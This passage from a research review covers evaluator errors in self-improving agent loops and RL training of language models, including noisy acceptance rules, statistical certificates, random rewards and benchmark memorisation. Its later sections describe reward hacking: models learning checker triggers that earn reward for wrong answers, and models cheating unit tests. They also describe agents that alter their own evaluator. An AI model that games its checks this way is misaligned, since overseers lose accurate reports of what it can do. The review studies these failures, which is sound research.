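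If the candidates are slightly harmful, the agent can get worse while every accepted change appears to help. Suppose all seven candidates in each round lower the agent's true score by one point, n is 3, and the current agent's measured score contains no error. At least one candidate will appear to be an improvement in 96% of rounds. Over ten rounds, a keep-if-better rule would lower the true score by almost ten points, while each accepted change would appear to raise it by about three.

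*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found something similar in small Qwen models that edited their prompts when no real gain was available. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve results on separate test questions. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

Hu and Tang saw such a decline in exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones. They suggest that reusing the same test tasks may partly protect the agent. An agent that won by luck keeps its inflated score, so later candidates must beat that score to replace it. This also blocks some real improvements.

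### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when extreme errors are more common. The paper defines the measured score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and considers only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t.

If X is light-tailed, meaning here that the chance of a large error falls faster than exponentially, and V has no upper bound, the average V of the accepted candidates rises without limit as t rises, because a very high score usually requires real quality as well as luck. If X is heavy-tailed, so that this chance falls more slowly than exponentially, and very high true values are much rarer than very large errors, the average V falls back to the average of all candidates. In that case, a very high score is more likely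 to come from one huge error, which could have happened to any candidate.

A bug in a test suite can have the same effect even if scores have a maximum. In the worked example with n = 3, suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of triggering a bug that gives it a perfect score regardless of its quality.

| Candidates per round | Expected true effect without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
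| 14 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| 100 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| 500 | +5.4 | −1.0 |

More candidates always help unless the bug is present. In that case, a large enough search almost always picks a candidate that triggered the bug, and the step does no better than a random edit.

Kwa and colleagues proved a related result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. The scores from two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but this is only indirect evidence about the errors. Their reassuring result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt this holds for real errors.

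### Noise thresholds in evolutionary algorithms

Researchers have proved how much noise some simple loops can tolerate over many rounds. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps one string of L bits. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/L, and keeps the copy if its score is at least as high. On the test problem OneMax, the score is the number of ones. A common form of noise flips one random bit with probability q before the evaluator scores the string.

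The algorithm finds the best string in polynomial time if q is at most on the order of (log L)/L. Above that order, the time grows faster than any polynomial. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, this threshold is about one faulty score in 145. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) credits the threshold to Droste's 2004 analysis and later papers.

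The threshold is low because improvements become rare near the optimum. When only one bit is wrong, about one copy in 2,700 corrects it without changing anything else, while most altered copies are worse. Even occasionally accepting a worse copy can then undo progress faster than the algorithm makes it. The algorithm usually plateaus below the optimum, because improvements become common again once the string has deteriorated a little.

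The limit is also strict for errors in the score itself. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) report in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* that, with normally distributed errors, noise-free speed on OneMax is proven for variances up to 1/(4 log L). For L = 1,000 bits, that is a standard deviation of less than a fifth of a bit. At a variance of 1, the running time is exponential.

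Testing several copies per round lets the algorithm tolerate much more noise. Antipov and colleagues proved that if the number of copies is at least a constant times log L, the algorithm tolerates a constant probability of noise on OneMax without increasing the order of its running time. For larger normally distributed errors, Dang and Lehre analysed an algorithm that maintains a population of strings. Its time bound, quoted in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021), grows as the seventh power of the error's standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation multiplies the bound by 128.

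Averaging repeated scores also works in theory, but the proof can require a very large number of them. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) shows that averaging 4L³ scores keeps the running time polynomial for OneMax, however often noise occurs. For 100 bits, that means scoring each string four million times. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) constructs a kind of noise that averaging can't overcome but a population of 3 log L strings can, although Antipov and colleagues consider this noise model artificial.

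Re-testing the current string every round can do harm. In the LeadingOnes problem, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so a single early error can hide most of the string's progress. With re-testing, the noise rate the algorithm can tolerate falls to the order of log L/L² for a string of L bits, or about seven faulty scores in a million for 1,000 bits. Antipov and Doerr proved that an algorithm that stores the first score instead can tolerate a constant noise rate. With one-bit mutations and noise in half of all evaluations, their time bound is only six times the noise-free one. A falsely high stored score delays progress until a copy matches it, but each re-test is another chance to discard a good string by mistake.

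Unlike these algorithms, language-model loops do not propose random bit flips and have no known optimum. Still, the comparison suggests that an error rate that is harmless early in a run may halt progress later, once good edits become rare.

### Certificates that survive repeated testing

A loop can require statistical evidence before it accepts a change, but an ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the loop checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it is favourable, it is more likely to accept a change that scored well by chance. Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee no matter how often the loop checks.

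ZayxShawn uses a test based on betting. The loop runs the candidate and the current agent on the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate at each remaining task, so the stake grows by half if only the candidate succeeds and shrinks by half if only the current agent does. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the candidate is no better than the current agent.

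Eight straight wins are enough for acceptance. Small improvements are less likely to be accepted, because the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two agents differ. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates may accept up to five on average.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that a loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement by dividing a total error budget, say 5%, among all the tests the loop will ever run. In one version, test number k gets 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, even in an endless run.

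This protection requires a lot of evidence. By one of their formulas, guaranteeing an 80% chance of accepting a true 3-point gain takes about 23,000 paired tests at the first attempt and about 36,000 at the tenth. A more efficient statistical test may need fewer, but the loops in Hu and Tang's study used at most 256 selection tasks.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) controls the share of accepted changes that do serious harm, which is a looser requirement. Gao, Qi and Cui compared acceptance rules on three benchmarks with two models, running each loop five times for 30 rounds. The table averages their results over the six combinations of benchmark and model. Drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier level of performance.

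| Acceptance rule | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Drawdown, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| ZayxShawn's betting test | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues, less strict version | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, stricter version | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues' rule | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The strictest rules accepted almost nothing. The more permissive certificates prevented nearly all setbacks, but their final gains were close to those of the keep-if-better rule. Hu and Tang likewise found that no acceptance rule they tested reliably beat keep-if-better over whole runs. On this evidence, certificates improve reliability more than they improve the average gain.

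Gao and colleagues' formal guarantee is weaker than their results. Their settings count a change as harmful only if it lowers performance by at least 10 points, and allow up to 30% of accepted changes to be harmful on average. A series of smaller losses could therefore add up to a large decline in performance without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem in medical prediction software, where researchers call it bio-creep.

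All these certificates depend on the evaluator. If the evaluator gives every agent the same score, every comparison is a tie and the betting test accepts no changes. Random errors make real improvements harder to confirm. Systematic errors can make the test accept a change that isn't an improvement. For example, if a judge scores long answers higher, more testing only strengthens the evidence that a wordier agent gets higher scores.

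Wu and colleagues state that the objective must stay fixed, the confirmation data must be valid for each new candidate, and the agent must be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of how much error budget remains. A self-improving agent may break these conditions by generating its own tasks or changing how it is judged. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but does not prove that the loop will fail. Its acceptance rule widens the margin of error to allow for the agent's effect on its test conditions, but the paper leaves open whether that is enough to control the overall error rate.

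## Training experiments with random errors and random rewards

When researchers flip rewards at random during training, language models usually still improve, as the theory predicts for a checker with a positive J. The shortfall compared with clean training ranges from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points, depending on how the errors are distributed across answers, the model and the training set-up. Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information, which the theory does not predict.

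### Flipping verdicts during training

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for a chosen share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report the results on MATH-500. With clean rewards, the model improved from 4.82% to 75.85%. With 40% of questions reversed, where J is only 0.2, it still reached 72.02%, about 95% of the gain from clean rewards. With half of the questions reversed, J is zero, and the model learned nothing.

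Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters which verdicts flip together. They used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem had three unit tests, and an answer's reward was the share it passed. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong checker. They then used accurate tests to score the trained models on 90 other problems.

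In the mildest version, each error reverses the verdicts on all answers to a question at once. These errors lowered Qwen3 8B's score late in training by less than one point at error rates up to 20%, and by about two points at 30%. At 40%, the model solved 75.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.4% with clean rewards. The small losses are uncertain because one validation problem is worth 1.1 points. At the 20% rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

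At a fixed error rate of 10%, the losses were larger when errors affected individual answers. The table gives the best validation score in each setting.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Every verdict on every answer to a question | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's verdicts on every answer to a question | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Every verdict on one answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
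| One test's verdict on one answer | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors in single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 points for errors shared by the whole group. The difference appears in both models, but its size is uncertain because each setting with single-answer errors had only one or two runs.

### Why shared errors do less damage

GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same question. If an error reverses every reward in a group, each advantage keeps its size but changes its sign. With an error rate of 10%, the model receives the correct advantages 90% of the time and their opposites 10% of the time, so on average it receives 80% of the clean signal.

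Errors on single answers also disturb groups that should produce no update. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. Reversing every verdict in the group still gives eight equal scores, so the model does not change. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer is marked wrong. If exactly one is, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Groups with all answers right become common as the model improves.

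The average signal is weaker too. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the formulas in the theory section give a gap of 3.33 between the average advantages of right and wrong answers under a perfect checker. Reversing 10% of groups reduces the gap to 2.67, while flipping 10% of single verdicts reduces it to 2.08. Plesner and colleagues caution that such algebra is a reason to expect a difference but does not prove which errors do more harm to the finished model.

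Even two kinds of shared error with the same rates can produce different updates. Suppose that in each group the checker has a 10% chance of rejecting all right answers and an independent 10% chance of accepting all wrong ones. The advantages are then correct in 81% of groups, reversed in 1% and zero in 18%. The average is again 80% of the clean signal, but far fewer updates go in the wrong direction.

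Errors made by a real judge follow neither pattern. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass each test. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges correctly predicted more than 90% of passes, so the smaller judge's weakness was predicting passes for tests that programs failed. Each result comes from a single run.

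### Larger losses in a different set-up

Random errors reduced accuracy much more in some of the experiments that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer, and mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average score but does not divide by the standard deviation. The tasks were school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. The table shows some of the final accuracies. The last column uses the correction described in the next subsection.

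| Model and task | J | Clean | With flips | With flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.8 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| | 0.5 | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.8 | 65.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| | 0.5 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.7 | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
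| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.7 | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The uncorrected losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points relative to clean training. A model with a large loss may still have improved on the starting model.

The same noise had very different effects on different models. At J = 0.3 on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Neither family was consistently more robust, however. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated heavy noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. That collapse may be partly due to existing instability, because in experiments by Plesner and colleagues Llama-3.1-8B declined from 65.8% to 50.5% by the end of training even with clean rewards.

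Training length matters because noise slows learning. Under Dr. GRPO, random errors multiply the average reward-driven update by exactly J, so at J = 0.1 a model needs about ten times as many small steps to make the same progress. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. They also used a KL penalty, which makes noisy training settle at a lower accuracy however long it lasts.

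They also left out ratio clipping, a common safeguard for training that updates a model several times on one batch of answers. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so some of the 30-point loss comes from the set-up. However, El Mansouri and colleagues concluded from the same test that clipping steadies training but does not remove the bias that errors cause.

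Uncorrected errors can also damage abilities outside the training task, and a loop that tests only the skill it is training would not detect the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which noisy training on mathematics lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Correcting the updates

The corrected rewards described in the theory section have the right average, but ordinary GRPO cancels the correction when it divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this in two ways. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. The other is to keep GRPO but divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been under a perfect checker. They calculate this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, minus the part that the checker's errors would add.

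Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average removes the constant part of each corrected reward, leaving the ordinary advantage multiplied by 1/J. At J = 0.5, the correction doubles the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. The scaling restores the average size of the update but also amplifies its random component, so the correction cannot recover information that the errors destroyed.

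The results only partly fit this description. For Qwen3-0.6B, the correction recovered about 55% of the loss at J = 0.5 and about 31% at J = 0.1. For Qwen3-4B, it recovered a quarter of the loss at J = 0.3. Llama-3.2-1B, however, scored up to 5 points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction can also act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training questions too closely. A poorly tuned clean run would also produce this result.

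The correction requires knowing the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers. They then counted how often a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers, misjudged the correct answers and the corrupted ones. By their bound, this sample is large enough to estimate J to within about a fifth of its value. But answers with altered numbers may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own, so the measured false positive rate may not match the rate during training.

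With real reward models and Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On a set of programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other. In one GRPO experiment, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% when the rewards were corrected without adjusting the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but their own algebra implies that correcting the rewards alone should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. The drop may therefore reflect chance variation between runs. Several of the reported gains are smaller than this drop, so they should be treated with caution.

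*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a correction of this type, called "backward", with a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate. That one rate can be enough if each accepted answer gets a weight of FN and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − FN). With FN = 0.2 and FP = 0.3, for example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so right answers average zero and wrong answers average −0.5. As long as J is positive, the update points in the right direction on average, whatever the false-positive rate is.

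This version avoids dividing by J, and Cai and colleagues found it more stable under heavy noise. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the sample is about 10% of rejections. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the correction raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of a real checker, the improvement was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

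Both methods assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the model's own wrong answers as false reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on these labels even with the true error rates. Both methods also need a trusted evaluator to label the calibration set or act as the second checker, so they cannot help a loop that has lost its only evaluator.

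### Rewards with no information

This loss is greatest when rewards are random. Random rewards still change the model, unlike constant rewards, because if a coin toss decides each answer's reward, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain both scores. The theory predicts that these changes have no preferred direction.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case that seems to contradict it. By Gupta and Joshi's account, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1 points it gained from true rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or became worse.

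Some researchers doubt that the gains are real. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) cite work by Oertell and colleagues that found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and flaws in the evaluation. One such flaw is a starting score that is too low. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when questions are put in the official chat template, a fixed dialogue format that the base model had not learned. Much of the apparent gain only returned the model to its score without the template. A version of the model that had learned the template before the experiment gained little.

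### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to ratio clipping. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average as long as the probability stays within the clipping limits. Outside the limits, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away, so the remaining pushes bring it back. A token that starts at 0.5 can rise above its upper limit of 0.6 or fall below its lower limit of 0.4. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can cross only its lower limit. Clipping therefore tends to make very likely tokens even more likely, which reinforces the model's most common behaviours.

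Shao and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math already has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, and that strengthening this habit helps with mathematics. This would explain why models with less useful habits do not benefit. Wu and colleagues found that the model's answers on MATH-500 before and after training overlapped more when the rewards were random than when they were correct, which also fits the idea that random rewards strengthen what a model already does.

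Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping is strong enough. They derive an upper bound on its effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but more predictable output is not always more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which an explanation based on Qwen's particular style of reasoning would not cover.

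### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues propose instead that Qwen's training data included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue from there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures were 0% and 2%. If the model has already memorized the answers, random updates may only need to make it more likely to retrieve them.

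To test this, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, made of whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems that take five steps to solve, and separately on 700 that take ten, and kept 300 of each for validation. Exact matches are rare because the answers have many decimals, so the correct reward rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the model's answer gets closer to the true value.

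With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave at most small gains, which shrank as the problems became longer. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed. These results match the theory's predictions for positive, zero and negative J, respectively.

The experiment makes memorisation a plausible cause of the large gains on MATH-500, but it changes the kind of problem as well as removing the leak. Better habits may help less with long decimal arithmetic than with competition mathematics. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would separate the two causes more cleanly.

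Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on incorrect rewards and tracked perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell, while that of the full text of the problems and answers rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

They then copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how often this restored the right answer. In Qwen, copying worked well up to layer 20 and failed abruptly at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening selected units in this part of the network raised or lowered performance on the leaked benchmarks. They found no comparable pattern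 in Llama.

This is good evidence that training changed a specific part of Qwen's network, but weaker evidence that the part stores leaked answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model can also improve this way by learning to present its answer properly. Their perplexity measurements come from training with incorrect rewards, which carry information, unlike random ones. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their benchmark without leaks, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute that small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

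### What the model is ready to learn

A third explanation is the strength of the model. Random rewards do harm when they reward wrong answers or penalise right ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so it suffers less damage and is more likely to improve. This could explain gains in several model families without assuming that any questions leaked. However, it is a better explanation of why strong models escape harm than of where a gain of 20 points comes from.

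In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested all three explanations on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either true or random rewards. The model's pre-training used mostly web text, and a later stage, called mid-training, added higher-quality text and material aimed at particular tasks. The table shows three of the checkpoints.

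| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | Close to zero | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Early mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | 13.5% | Large | +26.8 points |

Leaked test questions cannot explain these gains, because the problems were new. Yan and colleagues had also found no sign that OLMo-2-7B had memorised the benchmarks they examined. The model's familiarity with the type of problem may still matter, since random rewards produced gains only once it had started on its mid-training data.

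Individual runs varied widely around this average. Four of the eight runs from the early mid-training checkpoint reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have changed little on average. Mao and colleagues tested twelve mid-training checkpoints, and the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. It exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit in OLMo 2. The variation also makes random rewards useless on their own as a method of improvement, because picking out the successful runs requires a working evaluator.

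A second experiment separates the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the answers it is trained on. Mao and colleagues collected answers from two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, and assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each collection, 16 times each, with the same rewards for both checkpoints.

| Source of the answers | Mean gain, pre-training checkpoint | Mean gain, mid-training checkpoint |
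|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Mid-training checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from each collection. Chen and colleagues' argument about accidental rewards for wrong answers can explain why the second collection was more useful, but not why one model gained more than the other from the same collection. Current accuracy is also a poor predictor of how much a model can learn. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

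Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training a mid-training checkpoint on these prompts with random rewards raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the instruction was also random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The model could not have learned to solve the training questions, because they had no content. The instruction apparently led it to write as if working through a solution, and training happened to strengthen a useful way of writing one in some runs.

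Clipping alone does not explain these differences either. When Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoints without rewards, on worked solutions with the numbers masked, the largest improvements also came in mid-training. They use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. The term describes the pattern but does not explain why one run succeeds and another fails. They acknowledge that the cause may be superficial, such as the model more reliably producing answers it could already find.

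Leaked questions and the chat template probably account for much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, while the OLMo-2 results show that random rewards can sometimes bring out abilities without either. In both cases the improvement comes from the model and its prompts. Mao and colleagues prove that training with random rewards would be statistically the same under any definition of a right answer. A gain after training therefore does not show that the evaluator was informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards as a baseline and testing more than one model family on questions written after the models were trained.

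### Wrong rewards with a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that on many standard datasets such agents learn to perform well and safely even when the recorded rewards are all set to zero or all reversed in sign. Agents that collect their own experience are usually much more sensitive to such errors.

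Two features of offline learning explain this. First, the algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign a low value to actions the record does not cover, because they cannot check the consequences. An agent trained this way tends to choose behaviour that keeps it in familiar situations for a long time, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. Second, the record is biased towards certain behaviour. If it contains mostly recordings of a robot walking upright, falling would take the robot into situations the record barely covers, so the agent keeps walking even though walking earns no reward.

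The choice of data guides learning, as the reward normally would. Li and colleagues prove that learning can succeed with any reward from a given class, including a wrong one, if the data meet certain conditions. If the data also covered many ways of lying on the ground, the robot would no longer have to walk to stay within them, and a wrong reward could do more harm.

Most self-improving loops lack this protection because they generate their own data as they change. A KL penalty offers partly similar protection because it can limit the damage from a bad evaluator, but the behaviour it preserves is only as good as the starting model's. In offline learning, the recorded behaviour may be better than anything the agent could do at the start, which is why an agent with no useful reward can still improve.

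## Training experiments with errors the model can exploit, and with rewards it gives itself

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training, because a model cannot learn to cause them. If an error is exploitable, the model can learn to trigger it, and its score then rises whether or not its answers improve.

### Rare errors and common ones

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers per problem. Some errors were random, and others had a trigger, a feature that made the checker accept a wrong answer every time. The table shows how often the models solved new problems on the first attempt.

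| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

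The last three checkers never reject a right answer, so J equals 1 − FP and cannot be negative. The theory for random errors therefore predicts that a model trained with these checkers will improve or, at worst, not change. With the "python" trigger, both models instead lost nearly all their ability. Egashira and colleagues observed that this can happen even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

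A rare error can do this because a trigger gives one kind of wrong answer the full reward every time. Random errors give every kind of wrong answer the same average reward, so right answers still earn more on average. If a model solves each problem 20% of the time, about 41% of groups of four answers contain no right answer. When exactly one answer in such a group uses the trigger, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The trigger also works on every problem, whereas each problem has its own right answer, so updates from many problems strengthen the same habit.

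The checker that tolerated approximate answers accepted nearly everything by about step 50. All the answers in a group then scored 1, so the checker was in effect a constant evaluator, and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse final results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

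Even very common false negatives did much less harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect checker.

### What makes a model exploit an error

The two trigger words had different effects because models trained with "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while models trained with "python" wrote something resembling computer code and then gave an arbitrary number as the code's output.

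To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the rest. They trained OLMo about 60 times, each with a different three-word trigger that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of these runs show the pattern.

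| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

The table suggests a less simple relationship than the one in Gupta and Joshi's summary, where the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. That product is small in both the first and third rows, at about −0.008 and +0.011, but only the third run lost much accuracy.

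Egashira and colleagues explain the results by how the trigger's frequency changes during training. A rare trigger that accompanies wrong answers becomes rarer as the model learns the task, so the model never exploits it. A common one can come to dominate the model's answers before the model has learned much. A trigger that accompanies right answers spreads along with them, until the checker accepts everything and learning stops.

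The effect also depends on how often the checker wrongly rewards the trigger. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about step 100, eventually levelling off below its usual accuracy. When it worked only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly delayed. This may be because a right answer always earns 1, whereas a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average at that rate. Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more once the model succeeds more than half the time. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, which is a less likely reason because that measure does not depend on how often the checker errs.

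A model can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and its results were close to those from training with a perfect checker. Earlier training can teach a model the behaviour it needs to exploit an error. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated their tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this earlier training also learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off.

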